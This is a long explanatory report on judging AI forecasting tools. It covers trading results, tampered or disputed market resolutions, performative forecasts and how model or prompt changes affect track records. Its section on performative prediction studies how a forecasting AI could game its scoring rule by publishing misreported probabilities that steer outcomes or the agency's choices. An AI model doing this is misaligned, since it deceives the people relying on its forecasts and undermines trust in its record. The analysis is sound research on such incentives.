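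In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets, the same models lost an average of 1.1% in a month, and one made no trades. One xAI model won 71% of its settled positions there but still lost 1.85%. Developers have since replaced these models, but the gap between the two platforms shows how much returns depend on the setting.

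Records from other markets are also hard to interpret. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers thousands of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users and finds no sign that they could predict the direction of prices. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report a simulated stock account that gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is weak evidence about the language models the system was designed to use.

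Xu and colleagues recommend reporting separate figures for probability scores, returns, trading costs and the return of a passive investment. A customer who wants probabilities should look at the scores first. A large trading profit is a reason to ask for the forecasts behind it and the prices at which the system traded.

### The Financial Times test on Fed decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment, an interested party, reports that the newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onward and took steps to keep later information from it, and that the AI was about as accurate as the market.

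The AI's explanations suggest why. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said it had started from Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Financial Times concluded that the AI could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat the market by being more confident when they had reason to be. Before the Fed's September 2025 rate cut, they kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis that found the superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024–2025.

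The Fed decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions, and traders can predict most of them well by the day they are made. In September 2025, the superforecasters gained 0.0064 on the Brier score by saying 100% instead of 92%, but a surprise would have worsened their score by far more. The result is still a useful example of a tool that matches the market's accuracy by using market prices. Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers can't avoid following traders when they overreact. That is plausible for this system, but a developer could build one that makes its own forecast before it looks at any price.

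### When a summary of the crowd is enough

Some users only want to know what informed people expect. A reporter who writes that traders think a rate cut is likely needs an accurate account of the market, and an original forecast would be a distraction. A tool can help by finding the right market, checking that its resolution criteria match the reporter's question, and combining several prices. It should name the markets and give the time of each price so that the reporter can cite them instead of the AI. The models in *TimeSeek* did far worse than the market price shortly before a market closed, so at that stage repeating the price is also the safest forecast.

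A customer can test this kind of tool before outcomes are known by measuring how far its forecasts are from current prices. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 forecasts on open markets, with the market sites blocked. The average squared difference from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. A tool that copied the price exactly would score zero, which is the right score for a summary of the market but wouldn't show independent skill.

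A summary misleads a user who mistakes it for a second opinion. Suppose an agency sees a market price of 70%, asks a tool for a forecast, and gets 70%. The agreement should make the agency more confident that 70% is about right if the tool worked independently, but if the tool used the price, the agency is counting one source twice. The same mistake can happen with several tools that all use the same market price. If traders use the tools' forecasts, the price may later start to reflect them too.

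Copying the public price also doesn't help with the many questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will miss a deadline. An agency that needs those answers should ask for the tool's record from a test in which the developer withheld the price and blocked prediction market sites. For questions that do have a market, the agency should ask for the price at each scoring time and the Brier scores of the price, the tool and a combination of the two. The developer should fix the weights in that combination before the outcomes are known, because weights chosen afterwards can make almost any tool seem to add something.

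## Checking that outcomes were not tampered with

If a question is resolved incorrectly, a tool that forecast the event correctly loses points and one that got it wrong gains them. AI track records are at risk of this because benchmarks such as ForecastBench take many of their questions from prediction markets, where people can win or lose money depending on how a question is resolved.

A resolution can go wrong in four ways. Whoever resolves the question can make an honest mistake. The wording can be ambiguous, so that two careful readers reach different answers. Someone can interfere with the source that decides the question, such as a sensor or a news report. Or people with a stake in the outcome can gain control of the body that rules on it.

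### Honest errors and ambiguous wording

Outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly without any tampering. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 resolutions made by software, four were wrong. Even without errors, the outcome can depend on which source is used. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies Polymarket contracts that pay out if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Polymarket settles them on a price that combines many exchanges. Using the price on Binance, the largest exchange, would have produced the same outcome only about 85% of the time.

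At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage, and traders argued over whether that was a "performance". Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket decided it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. An 80% forecast of a performance would therefore have a Brier loss of 0.04 in a record based on Polymarket and be missing from one based on Kalshi.

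Another Polymarket contract was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May 2026. The Defiant reports that the sale closed before the deadline but the company's filing appeared on June 1. The contract resolved No after a vote, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. A tool that had correctly predicted the sale would have been marked wrong.

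### The Paris temperature sensor

Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature with a single weather station that Météo-France, the national forecasting service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 6, 2026, the station's reading suddenly rose by 4°C. On April 15, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall when the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the station's high for the day. The contracts for those two days had attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than twice the usual volume for Paris that month.

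NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would go above 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The payout implies a probability of about 0.6%. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical size, and the trader later deleted the account. Euronews (2026) reports that a user made almost €30,000 on the April 6 temperature spike.

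The evidence of tampering is strong. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on physical findings on an instrument as well as the sensor data. No one has proven who did it, how, or whether the winning traders were involved. According to online rumours, someone used a hair dryer or a lighter. The police declined to answer questions in April, and no arrest or confirmed method appears to have become public since. Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport on April 19.

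Polymarket arguably followed its own rules, because the contracts were about what the station would record. But people use weather forecasts to learn about the actual weather. A tool that gave the spike a 0.6% chance, as the market did, would have had a log loss of about 5.2 even though its forecast was right about the temperature in Paris.

### Threats against a reporter

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Polymarket users could bet on whether Iran would strike Israel on March 10. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count. That day Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. His post appeared to settle the bet as Yes. But the Israeli army's daily report mentioned no strike, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*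 (2026), and some bettors argued that the explosion came from debris of an intercepted missile.

Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Strangers first emailed him politely to ask for a correction. Then a forged email circulated in which he seemed to promise one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to change the report. Finally, someone calling himself Haim threatened him, mentioning his home and family and saying Fabian was about to cost a group of bettors $900,000. Fabian did not change the report and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

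The Washington Post reviewed messages from Haim, so the threats are well documented, but the sender's identity and the $900,000 stake are not. Fabian was confident that he had seen a warhead explode, because the blast was large and the army had told him so. An army spokesperson had nothing to add on March 16, when the market was still open and traders heavily favoured Yes. Particle.news' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*, a machine-written summary and therefore a weak source, says that the army later confirmed that nobody had intercepted the missile.

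The Washington Post counted only about $200,000 at stake at the end of March 10 and another $7 million bet during the dispute. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million. Most of the money was therefore bet after the missile had landed, on what the ruling would be. Fabian told the newspaper that he had considered changing the post because the detail didn't really matter. Bettors can easily target facts like this because hardly anyone else will check them, and another reporter might give in.

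### How token holders settle disputes

Polymarket leaves disputed questions to UMA, a separate system whose users hold a cryptocurrency of the same name. The process has four steps:

1. A proposer states the outcome and posts a bond, a sum of money that a wrong proposer can lose. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a reform that restricts this step to approved proposers.
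2. Anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of their own. NexusFi, a trading site, gives typical figures of $750 for the bond and two hours for the window. If nobody objects, the outcome stands.
3. A first dispute starts a new round of proposals.
4. A second dispute sends the question to a vote, in which holders of more tokens have more votes.

Trading continues during the vote on a disputed Polymarket outcome, so voters can bet on a result they help decide (Finance Magnates, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that some voters held positions in the markets they ruled on. According to Outlook Money, nine wallets cast about half of all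 votes on Polymarket disputes over three years.

Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* quotes a Polymarket spokeswoman as saying that only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote. But the contracts that do include some of the largest. Outlook Money counted 230 of them in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, or over $4 million each on average.

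The best-known allegation of capture concerns a $7 million contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025. It resolved Yes in March, although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. Critics alleged that one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused to issue refunds. The resolution looks wrong on any ordinary reading of the question. Capture is harder to prove, because a quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must also have voted Yes. They may have been persuaded, honestly or not. Several people told DL News in 2025 that well-timed arguments could sway a UMA vote.

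### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

If a contract depends on the price of an asset, a bettor can interfere with the outcome by trading the asset. Polymarket launched its five-minute Bitcoin contract on February 12, 2026. Dai and colleagues found that net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds before each settlement rose by about 50% after the launch. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news would have lasted.

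Dai and colleagues classified about 1,600 contracts as manipulated because they were in the 10% with the most unusual late order flow. When the late orders in this group went against a side priced at a 90–100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, while such favourites lost 1% of the time in normal contracts. They also identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts in two months and broke even on the others.

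The 34% somewhat overstates the effect of manipulation, because selecting contracts with large late orders against the favourite will turn up many upsets, whatever the traders' motives. Dai and colleagues also identified the manipulators by their profits, without direct evidence of intent.

A change in the rules gives better evidence. On August 7, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the surge in late orders largely disappeared. The 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the wallets were selected for their earlier profits.

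A buyer who saw only these wallets' trading returns might mistake the wallets for excellent forecasters of Bitcoin. An honest tool that gave the favourite a 95% chance would have looked overconfident.

### What false outcomes do to a score

Suppose that each resolution has a 2% chance of being the opposite of the truth, whatever the question. If an event has probability q, the probability that the official record says Yes is

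r = 0.98q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.96q.

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting r, because the scorer sees only the official record. At q = 50% the two are equal, and at 70% they differ by less than a point. But r can never go above 98% or below 2%. For an event with a 99.9% chance, r is 97.9%, and the expected log losses are:

| Forecast | All resolutions correct | 2% of resolutions false |
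|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.146 |
| 97.9% | 0.025 | 0.102 |

The tool that reports the event's true probability gets the better log score when all resolutions are correct, but when 2% are wrong it gets the worse one, and by a larger margin. This explains why capping forecasts improved the log score in the simple model by Paleka and colleagues. The Brier score is much less sensitive to false resolutions. When 2% of them are false, reporting 99.9% instead of 97.9% adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss.

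A tool that has learned to report 97.9% forecasts the official decision accurately but understates the chance of the event itself. The difference matters little to a newsroom, but a tool that never forecasts below 2% could badly mislead a public agency deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster.

False resolutions can also change which of two closely matched tools scores better. Suppose Tool A assigns 99% probability to the true outcome of each question and Tool B assigns 90%. When a question is resolved correctly, A's log loss is 0.095 lower than B's. When a question is resolved falsely, A's log loss is 2.30 higher, which cancels its lead from 24 correctly resolved questions. The two tools would tie at a 4% error rate, about the rate Bosse and colleagues found for their software.

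A difference of 2.30 is about 230 points on Metaculus's scale, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in the August 2026 Metaculus Cup standings. A single false resolution could therefore have changed the order of the leaders.

Tampering can do more damage than equally frequent random errors. The payout is largest when traders consider an outcome nearly impossible, as they did in Paris on April 15, so a cheat has reason to target the questions on which good forecasters are most confident.

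### Fake inputs

Scorers should treat false evidence differently from tampered outcomes. In August 2026, a fake poll raised concerns about prediction markets ahead of the American midterm elections. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the poll may not have been an attempt to rig them. A fake poll can mislead a tool about who is ahead, but it doesn't change the vote count. If the tool relied on the poll and forecast badly, the scorer should keep the question and the bad score, because checking sources is part of forecasting.

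The forged email in Fabian's name was false evidence for anyone forecasting the vote, and it would also have produced a false outcome if it had convinced enough token holders.

### Defences and their costs

An organiser can require several sources to agree. Nearby weather stations would have exposed the Paris spikes, and using the median of three stations would have kept the spikes from affecting the result. But the sources have to be independent. The Bitcoin contract combined prices from many exchanges, yet moving the price on one exchange still worked because traders who profit from price gaps bring the other exchanges' prices to match. Requiring several sources also leaves more questions undecided. If the March 10 contract had needed written confirmation from the army, it might have stayed open for weeks or wrongly resolved No.

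Changing the data source can create a conflict of interest. On August 14, Kalshi replaced the National Weather Service with The Weather Company as the source for its New York temperature contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) reports that The Weather Company can earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts through its links.

Longer measurement windows make brief manipulation less effective. A false rise of 5°C that lasted 12 minutes would add only 1°C to an hourly average. A longer contract also helped for Bitcoin. Late order flow rose by only about 7% when Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled, and Dai and colleagues detected no effect on the price. But a longer window also changes the question. An hourly average can miss a real peak that some users need to know about.

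Annulment removes a corrupted question from everyone's score. The organiser should write down the grounds for annulment before the forecasts arrive, such as a report of tampering from a sensor's owner. An organiser who decides afterwards can favour one tool, even unintentionally. Annulment also gives anyone who is about to lose a reason to raise false doubts about the outcome. Surprising outcomes probably attract more disputes than expected ones, so a rule that annuls questions too readily would make overconfident tools look better than they are.

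An easier check is to rescore the forecasts. The organiser publishes the scores on all questions and again without the disputed ones. A lead of 0.01 in average log loss over 300 questions is a total of only 3, and a single question can account for that much, so a lead that depends on disputed questions should count as a tie. The organiser should take the list of disputed questions from the platform's log, because a developer will tend to find fault with the questions on which its tool lost. Rescoring does not correct for tampering that nobody noticed.

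The people who resolve questions should not have bets on them. Polymarket would find a ban on such bets hard to enforce, because UMA voters are mostly anonymous and can use several wallets. A ban is easier to enforce on named staff, but someone has to pay them, and users have to trust the organisation that employs them. An agency running its own trial could have two employees resolve each question separately, without seeing the forecasts, and send disagreements to a third. Resolving every question twice would double the staff time, to about 130 hours for 300 questions.

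## Scoring forecasts that change what happens

A forecaster can change an outcome without meaning to, by publishing a number that people act on. If a widely read tool forecasts a 90% chance of a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender that predicts a default, charges the applicant a high interest rate because of it, and so makes the default more likely. These forecasts are self-fulfilling, but others are self-defeating, such as a warning of a shortage that leads people to stock up in time. An election forecast could be either, because giving a candidate a 95% chance of winning may keep the candidate's supporters at home or persuade the opponent's donors to give up.

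A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it describes. The standard theory of proper scoring rules excludes such forecasts because it assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

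### Why a heeded warning scores as an error

Suppose a hospital has an 80% chance of running out of a drug if it does nothing and a 10% chance if it orders more. A tool publishes the 80% forecast, the hospital orders more, and the drug lasts. The tool's Brier loss is 0.64. Its expected loss once the hospital has ordered is 0.58, more than twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets.

The tool can't fix this by publishing a more accurate number, because no forecast stays correct once it is published. If the hospital orders whenever the forecast is at least 50%, a forecast at or above that level makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme version, in which a developer who keeps retraining a model on the latest outcomes alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. The hospital's tool would get its best expected score, 0.25,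 by publishing exactly 50%, the lowest forecast that triggers the order. Once the hospital has placed the order, that forecast is 40 percentage points too high.

### When the score rewards steering

Now suppose that publishing p makes the event's probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, so p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is 50%. The expected Brier loss is

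q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

The expected Brier score is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, the worst possible report, and 0.10 for 0% or 100%. A tool that publishes 100% makes the event 90% likely, so its forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, yet its expected score is much better than that of 50%, the only accurate forecast. The log score has the same flaw. Its best reports are about 4% and 96%, with an expected loss of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for an honest 50%.

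The proof that the Brier score is proper relied on the forecaster being unable to change q(1 − q), the event's own uncertainty. Here the tool can reduce q(1 − q) from 0.25 to 0.09 by making the event more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any one of them makes a run exactly that likely. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% as equally good, with an expected loss of 0.09 each, although depositors would strongly prefer 10%. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, the AI gets its best expected score by publishing 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

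A calibration check would not reveal the problem. If a tool published a 90% chance of a run for many such banks, about 90% of them would have runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still pass any accuracy test that uses limited computing power.

How far a tool gains by misreporting depends on its influence, meaning how many points the event's probability moves for each point added to the forecast. If the self-consistent forecast is 70%, the Brier score rewards these reports:

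| Influence | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% |

Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, the error equals the influence times the report's distance from 50%. For most tournament questions, this error is negligible. With an influence of 0.01, a tool that reports 90% is off by 0.4 percentage points.

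Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster who knows how people will respond to a forecast and wants only the best expected score. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from publishing it, unless the forecast is at an extreme. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known upper limit. But the rewards must then vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

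### Whether an AI tool would learn to steer

Ordinary training on past events gives a model no reward for steering outcomes, because its forecasts cannot change what has already happened. Retraining a model on the results of its own forecasts can also be harmless. In the 0.1 + 0.8p example, a tool that starts at 90% and then repeatedly forecasts the frequency it has just observed moves to 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss function is well behaved and the forecasts' influence on outcomes is small enough. For the squared error of a single probability, small enough means below 1.

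*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the assumptions about how people respond. It shows that any no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, reaches predictions that look optimal given the outcomes they produced. The guarantee may require randomized predictions. It also doesn't ensure that those outcomes are good. In the bank-run example, retraining can settle at either 10% or 90%.

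Hudson (2024) suggests in *Joint Scoring Rules* that steering could also arise when models search for the forecast with the best expected score, or when competition favours whichever system scores best. A developer who runs twenty variants on live questions and keeps the winner could therefore select for steering without intending to. None of these papers reports this happening in a commercial forecasting tool.

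### Forecasts for each possible decision

When a forecast affects the outcome by influencing someone's decision, the tool can give a separate probability for each option. The hospital's tool would give 80% without an order and 10% with one. If the hospital places an order, the scorer uses only the 10%, and the tool's expected loss is 0.09 instead of 0.58. Decision markets apply the same idea to trading by running a market for each option and refunding trades on the options not chosen.

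Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that choosing actions based on a tool's forecasts creates a new incentive to misreport. In an example of theirs that Hudson retells, one action has a 50% chance of success and another 25%. Suppose these are vaccination campaigns in schools and in clinics. If the tool reports these chances accurately, the agency picks schools, and the tool's expected log loss is 0.69. If the tool instead gives schools 20% and still gives clinics 25%, the agency picks clinics, where failure is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Nobody can score the false forecast about schools because that campaign never runs. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the agency always picks the option with the best forecast.

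*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The scorer then divides each score by the probability that the agency would choose that option. In the campaign example, this makes the expected total loss 1.26 for an honest tool and 1.48 for the lying one, whichever campaign the agency prefers. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score and don't mind risk.

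The agency must therefore sometimes pick an option it believes is worse. The chance of this can be tiny, but if it is 1 in 100, the scorer multiplies the rare result by 100, so one unusual outcome can dominate the record. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls the requirement a hurdle for decisions about loans and construction projects. Chen and colleagues also study a way to avoid it, in which an expert recommends an action and gets a reward based on how good the result is for the decision maker. The agency then has to put a value on each outcome, and it gets no probabilities to score.

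Hudson avoids both problems by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the others, and the agency believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one tool gives the school campaign 20% and another gives it the correct 50%. The agency picks the school campaign, and the tool that forecast 20% scores −0.22. If both tools forecast 20%, either can gain 0.22 by changing its forecast to 50%. Steering the agency towards a predictable option doesn't improve a tool's score, because the other tool's forecast becomes easier too.

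Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the agency takes its preferred action and gets honest forecasts about it, and that only scores of this zero-sum kind can achieve this. The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which no real tool does. Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated setting designed to reward influence. Networks trained with ordinary scoring learned to steer the choice, while those trained with zero-sum scoring did not. These results don't show how well the method would work with commercial tools on real decisions.

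Metaculus's peer score also subtracts the other forecasters' average score, but that doesn't prevent a tool from steering the outcome of an ordinary question. In the 0.1 + 0.8p example, a tool that publishes 100% has an expected Brier loss of 0.10, while rivals who forecast 50% and can't influence the outcome have one of 0.25. Hudson's method requires forecasts conditional on the decision through which they influence the outcome.

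### Evidence that AI forecasts move people

Experiments have shown that AI advice changes individual forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues randomly assigned 991 people to different AI assistants and asked them six forecasting questions. Those with a strong assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no forecasts. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates improved accuracy. The data did not consistently show that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike.

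*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports that, in a forecasting game with 69 participants, people who saw advice from two AI sources gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight. But people don't always act on advice they like. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice.

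The evidence for an effect on whole crowds is much weaker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single source, so consulting several would barely help.

That conclusion is too strong, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80. The models may well share mistakes, but testing that requires a measure that removes the effect of the outcome.

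Spiro also tested whether such errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but after allowing for its movement towards the true outcome, the shift was only about 2% of the distance to those forecasts (95% interval −3% to 7%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

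The study also used the first crowd forecast made after February 1, 2023 as the crowd's later forecast. ChatGPT was two months old then and none of the three tested models existed, so the study gives almost no information about the influence of AI forecasters in 2026.

None of these studies measured whether publishing an AI forecast changed the event. *Programming Prescience* (2026) leaves the question of how audiences use AI forecasts in journalism and elections to future research. There is a precedent in finance, though. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites MacKenzie and Millo's research on the Black–Scholes–Merton option-pricing model, which became more accurate as traders adopted it.

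AI forecasts could have a similar effect through market prices. A bot that trades on its forecasts tends to push prices towards them, and people who never use the bot may then act on those prices. Alexander met another founder in 2026 who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. If many traders use similar models, they could also be wrong together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a small language model traded in a simulated market and were all correct or all wrong far more often than independent traders would have been.

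### What each remedy costs

A developer can remove a forecast's influence by sealing it until the outcome is known. The hospital's tool would then get a fair score for its 80% forecast, but the hospital would probably run out of the drug. A compromise is to seal a random tenth of the forecasts and score only those. If the tool can't identify the sealed forecasts, it scores best by reporting the chance of the event if nobody sees the forecast. The hospital needs that number to decide whether to order. With 300 questions, the hospital would go without 30 forecasts, and 30 outcomes are too few for a precise score. Sealing also fails if the vendor sells the same forecast to somebody else who acts on it.

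An organisation that seals some forecasts and publishes others can also test whether publication affects what happens, by comparing how often the events occur in each group. If publication raises the frequency from 50% to 60%, the organisation would need about 385 independent questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Conditional forecasts let the hospital use every warning. But the 80% that justified the order is never scored, so that number could be too high every time without hurting the tool's record. The options also have to be precise, because if one is defined only as "with an order", the forecast may still influence how much the hospital orders.

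Randomizing some decisions would test the forecasts for both options. This is reasonable for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which of two reminder letters to send, but unacceptable for an evacuation. With several forecasters and Hudson's scoring, an agency can limit the random choice to options it would accept anyway.

The simplest remedy is to score the tool on questions it can't influence, such as earthquakes or the inflation figure for a month that has already ended. This needs no special scoring rule, and people can still use the tool's ordinary forecasts, but it provides no evidence about how well the tool anticipates people's reactions to its own forecasts. A newsroom can't randomize bank runs, so it will mostly have to rely on such questions. Before it publishes a high probability of a run, it should ask the vendor whether the tool took into account that depositors would read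 the forecast.

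## Deciding whether a record survives a change of model, scaffold or prompt

A forecasting record describes a tool as it was when it made the forecasts. Outcomes take weeks or months to arrive, and by then the developer has often released a newer version.

Bastani and colleagues could not rank OpenAI's GPT-5 until about October 20, 2025, because it first took part in ForecastBench on August 31 and the benchmark has a 50-day wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary leaderboard, which leaves out market questions, takes only about ten days. Metaculus is slower. Wilson published the results of its spring 2026 tournament on September 2, 20 weeks after it ended on April 15.

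Some tools change before their results appear. Cassi AI's system led ForecastBench in July 2026, but the company had revised how its agent gathers and organises information since the institute described the system in January. Bastani and colleagues measured a year of AI progress using xAI's Grok 4.20 entry, which was a preview version from October 2025. A customer reading about either result has to judge how much of it applies to the version now on offer.

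### How much each part matters

In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked more than 60 of its own bots against each other. Nearly all used the same prompt with different models. These are some of the average peer scores, where zero is the average bot:

| Model | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
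| GPT-5.2, high | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.47 | 3.68 to 9.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 5.89 | 1.79 to 10.00 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.56 | 1.33 to 7.79 |

GPT-5.1's score fell 6.8 points when Metaculus lowered its reasoning effort, a larger drop than the 5.4-point gap between first and twelfth place. On a yes-or-no question, 6.8 points is roughly the difference between assigning the actual outcome a probability of 64% and 60%. A developer could make the same change to save money and still truthfully advertise that the tool runs on GPT-5.1.

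A newer model does not always forecast better. GPT-5.2 scored 2.7 points lower than GPT-5.1 at high effort and 1.9 points higher at standard effort, and either difference could be due to chance. Metaculus surveyed the builders of the competing bots and found a correlation of only 0.14 between the release date of a bot's main model and the bot's score.

Scaffolds can matter as much as models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, according to Metaculus. Part of that gap is probably luck, since Metaculus picked the five for their high scores. But it fits a longer trend in which Metaculus's best simple bot fell from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concluded from its autumn survey that scaffolds make a much larger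 difference once everyone uses a leading model.

A prompt that does better in development tests may not do better in live forecasting. Metaculus used software to search for a better prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each candidate by how close its forecasts came to the Metaculus community's. The winning prompt beat the standard one on that test but did worse in live forecasting in autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 points against 4.71 over about 350 questions. The community's forecasts may have been out of date, or the development questions may have been unrepresentative, but Metaculus has not tested these explanations. The live gap is also small enough to be luck. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among Metaculus's own bots, with 6.84 points.

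A prompt's benefit can also disappear when the developer changes the model. Wilson found that the best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked well with two other OpenAI models, but not with Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Because a prompt's effect depends on the model, a developer who changes both has to test the combination rather than add up their separate effects.

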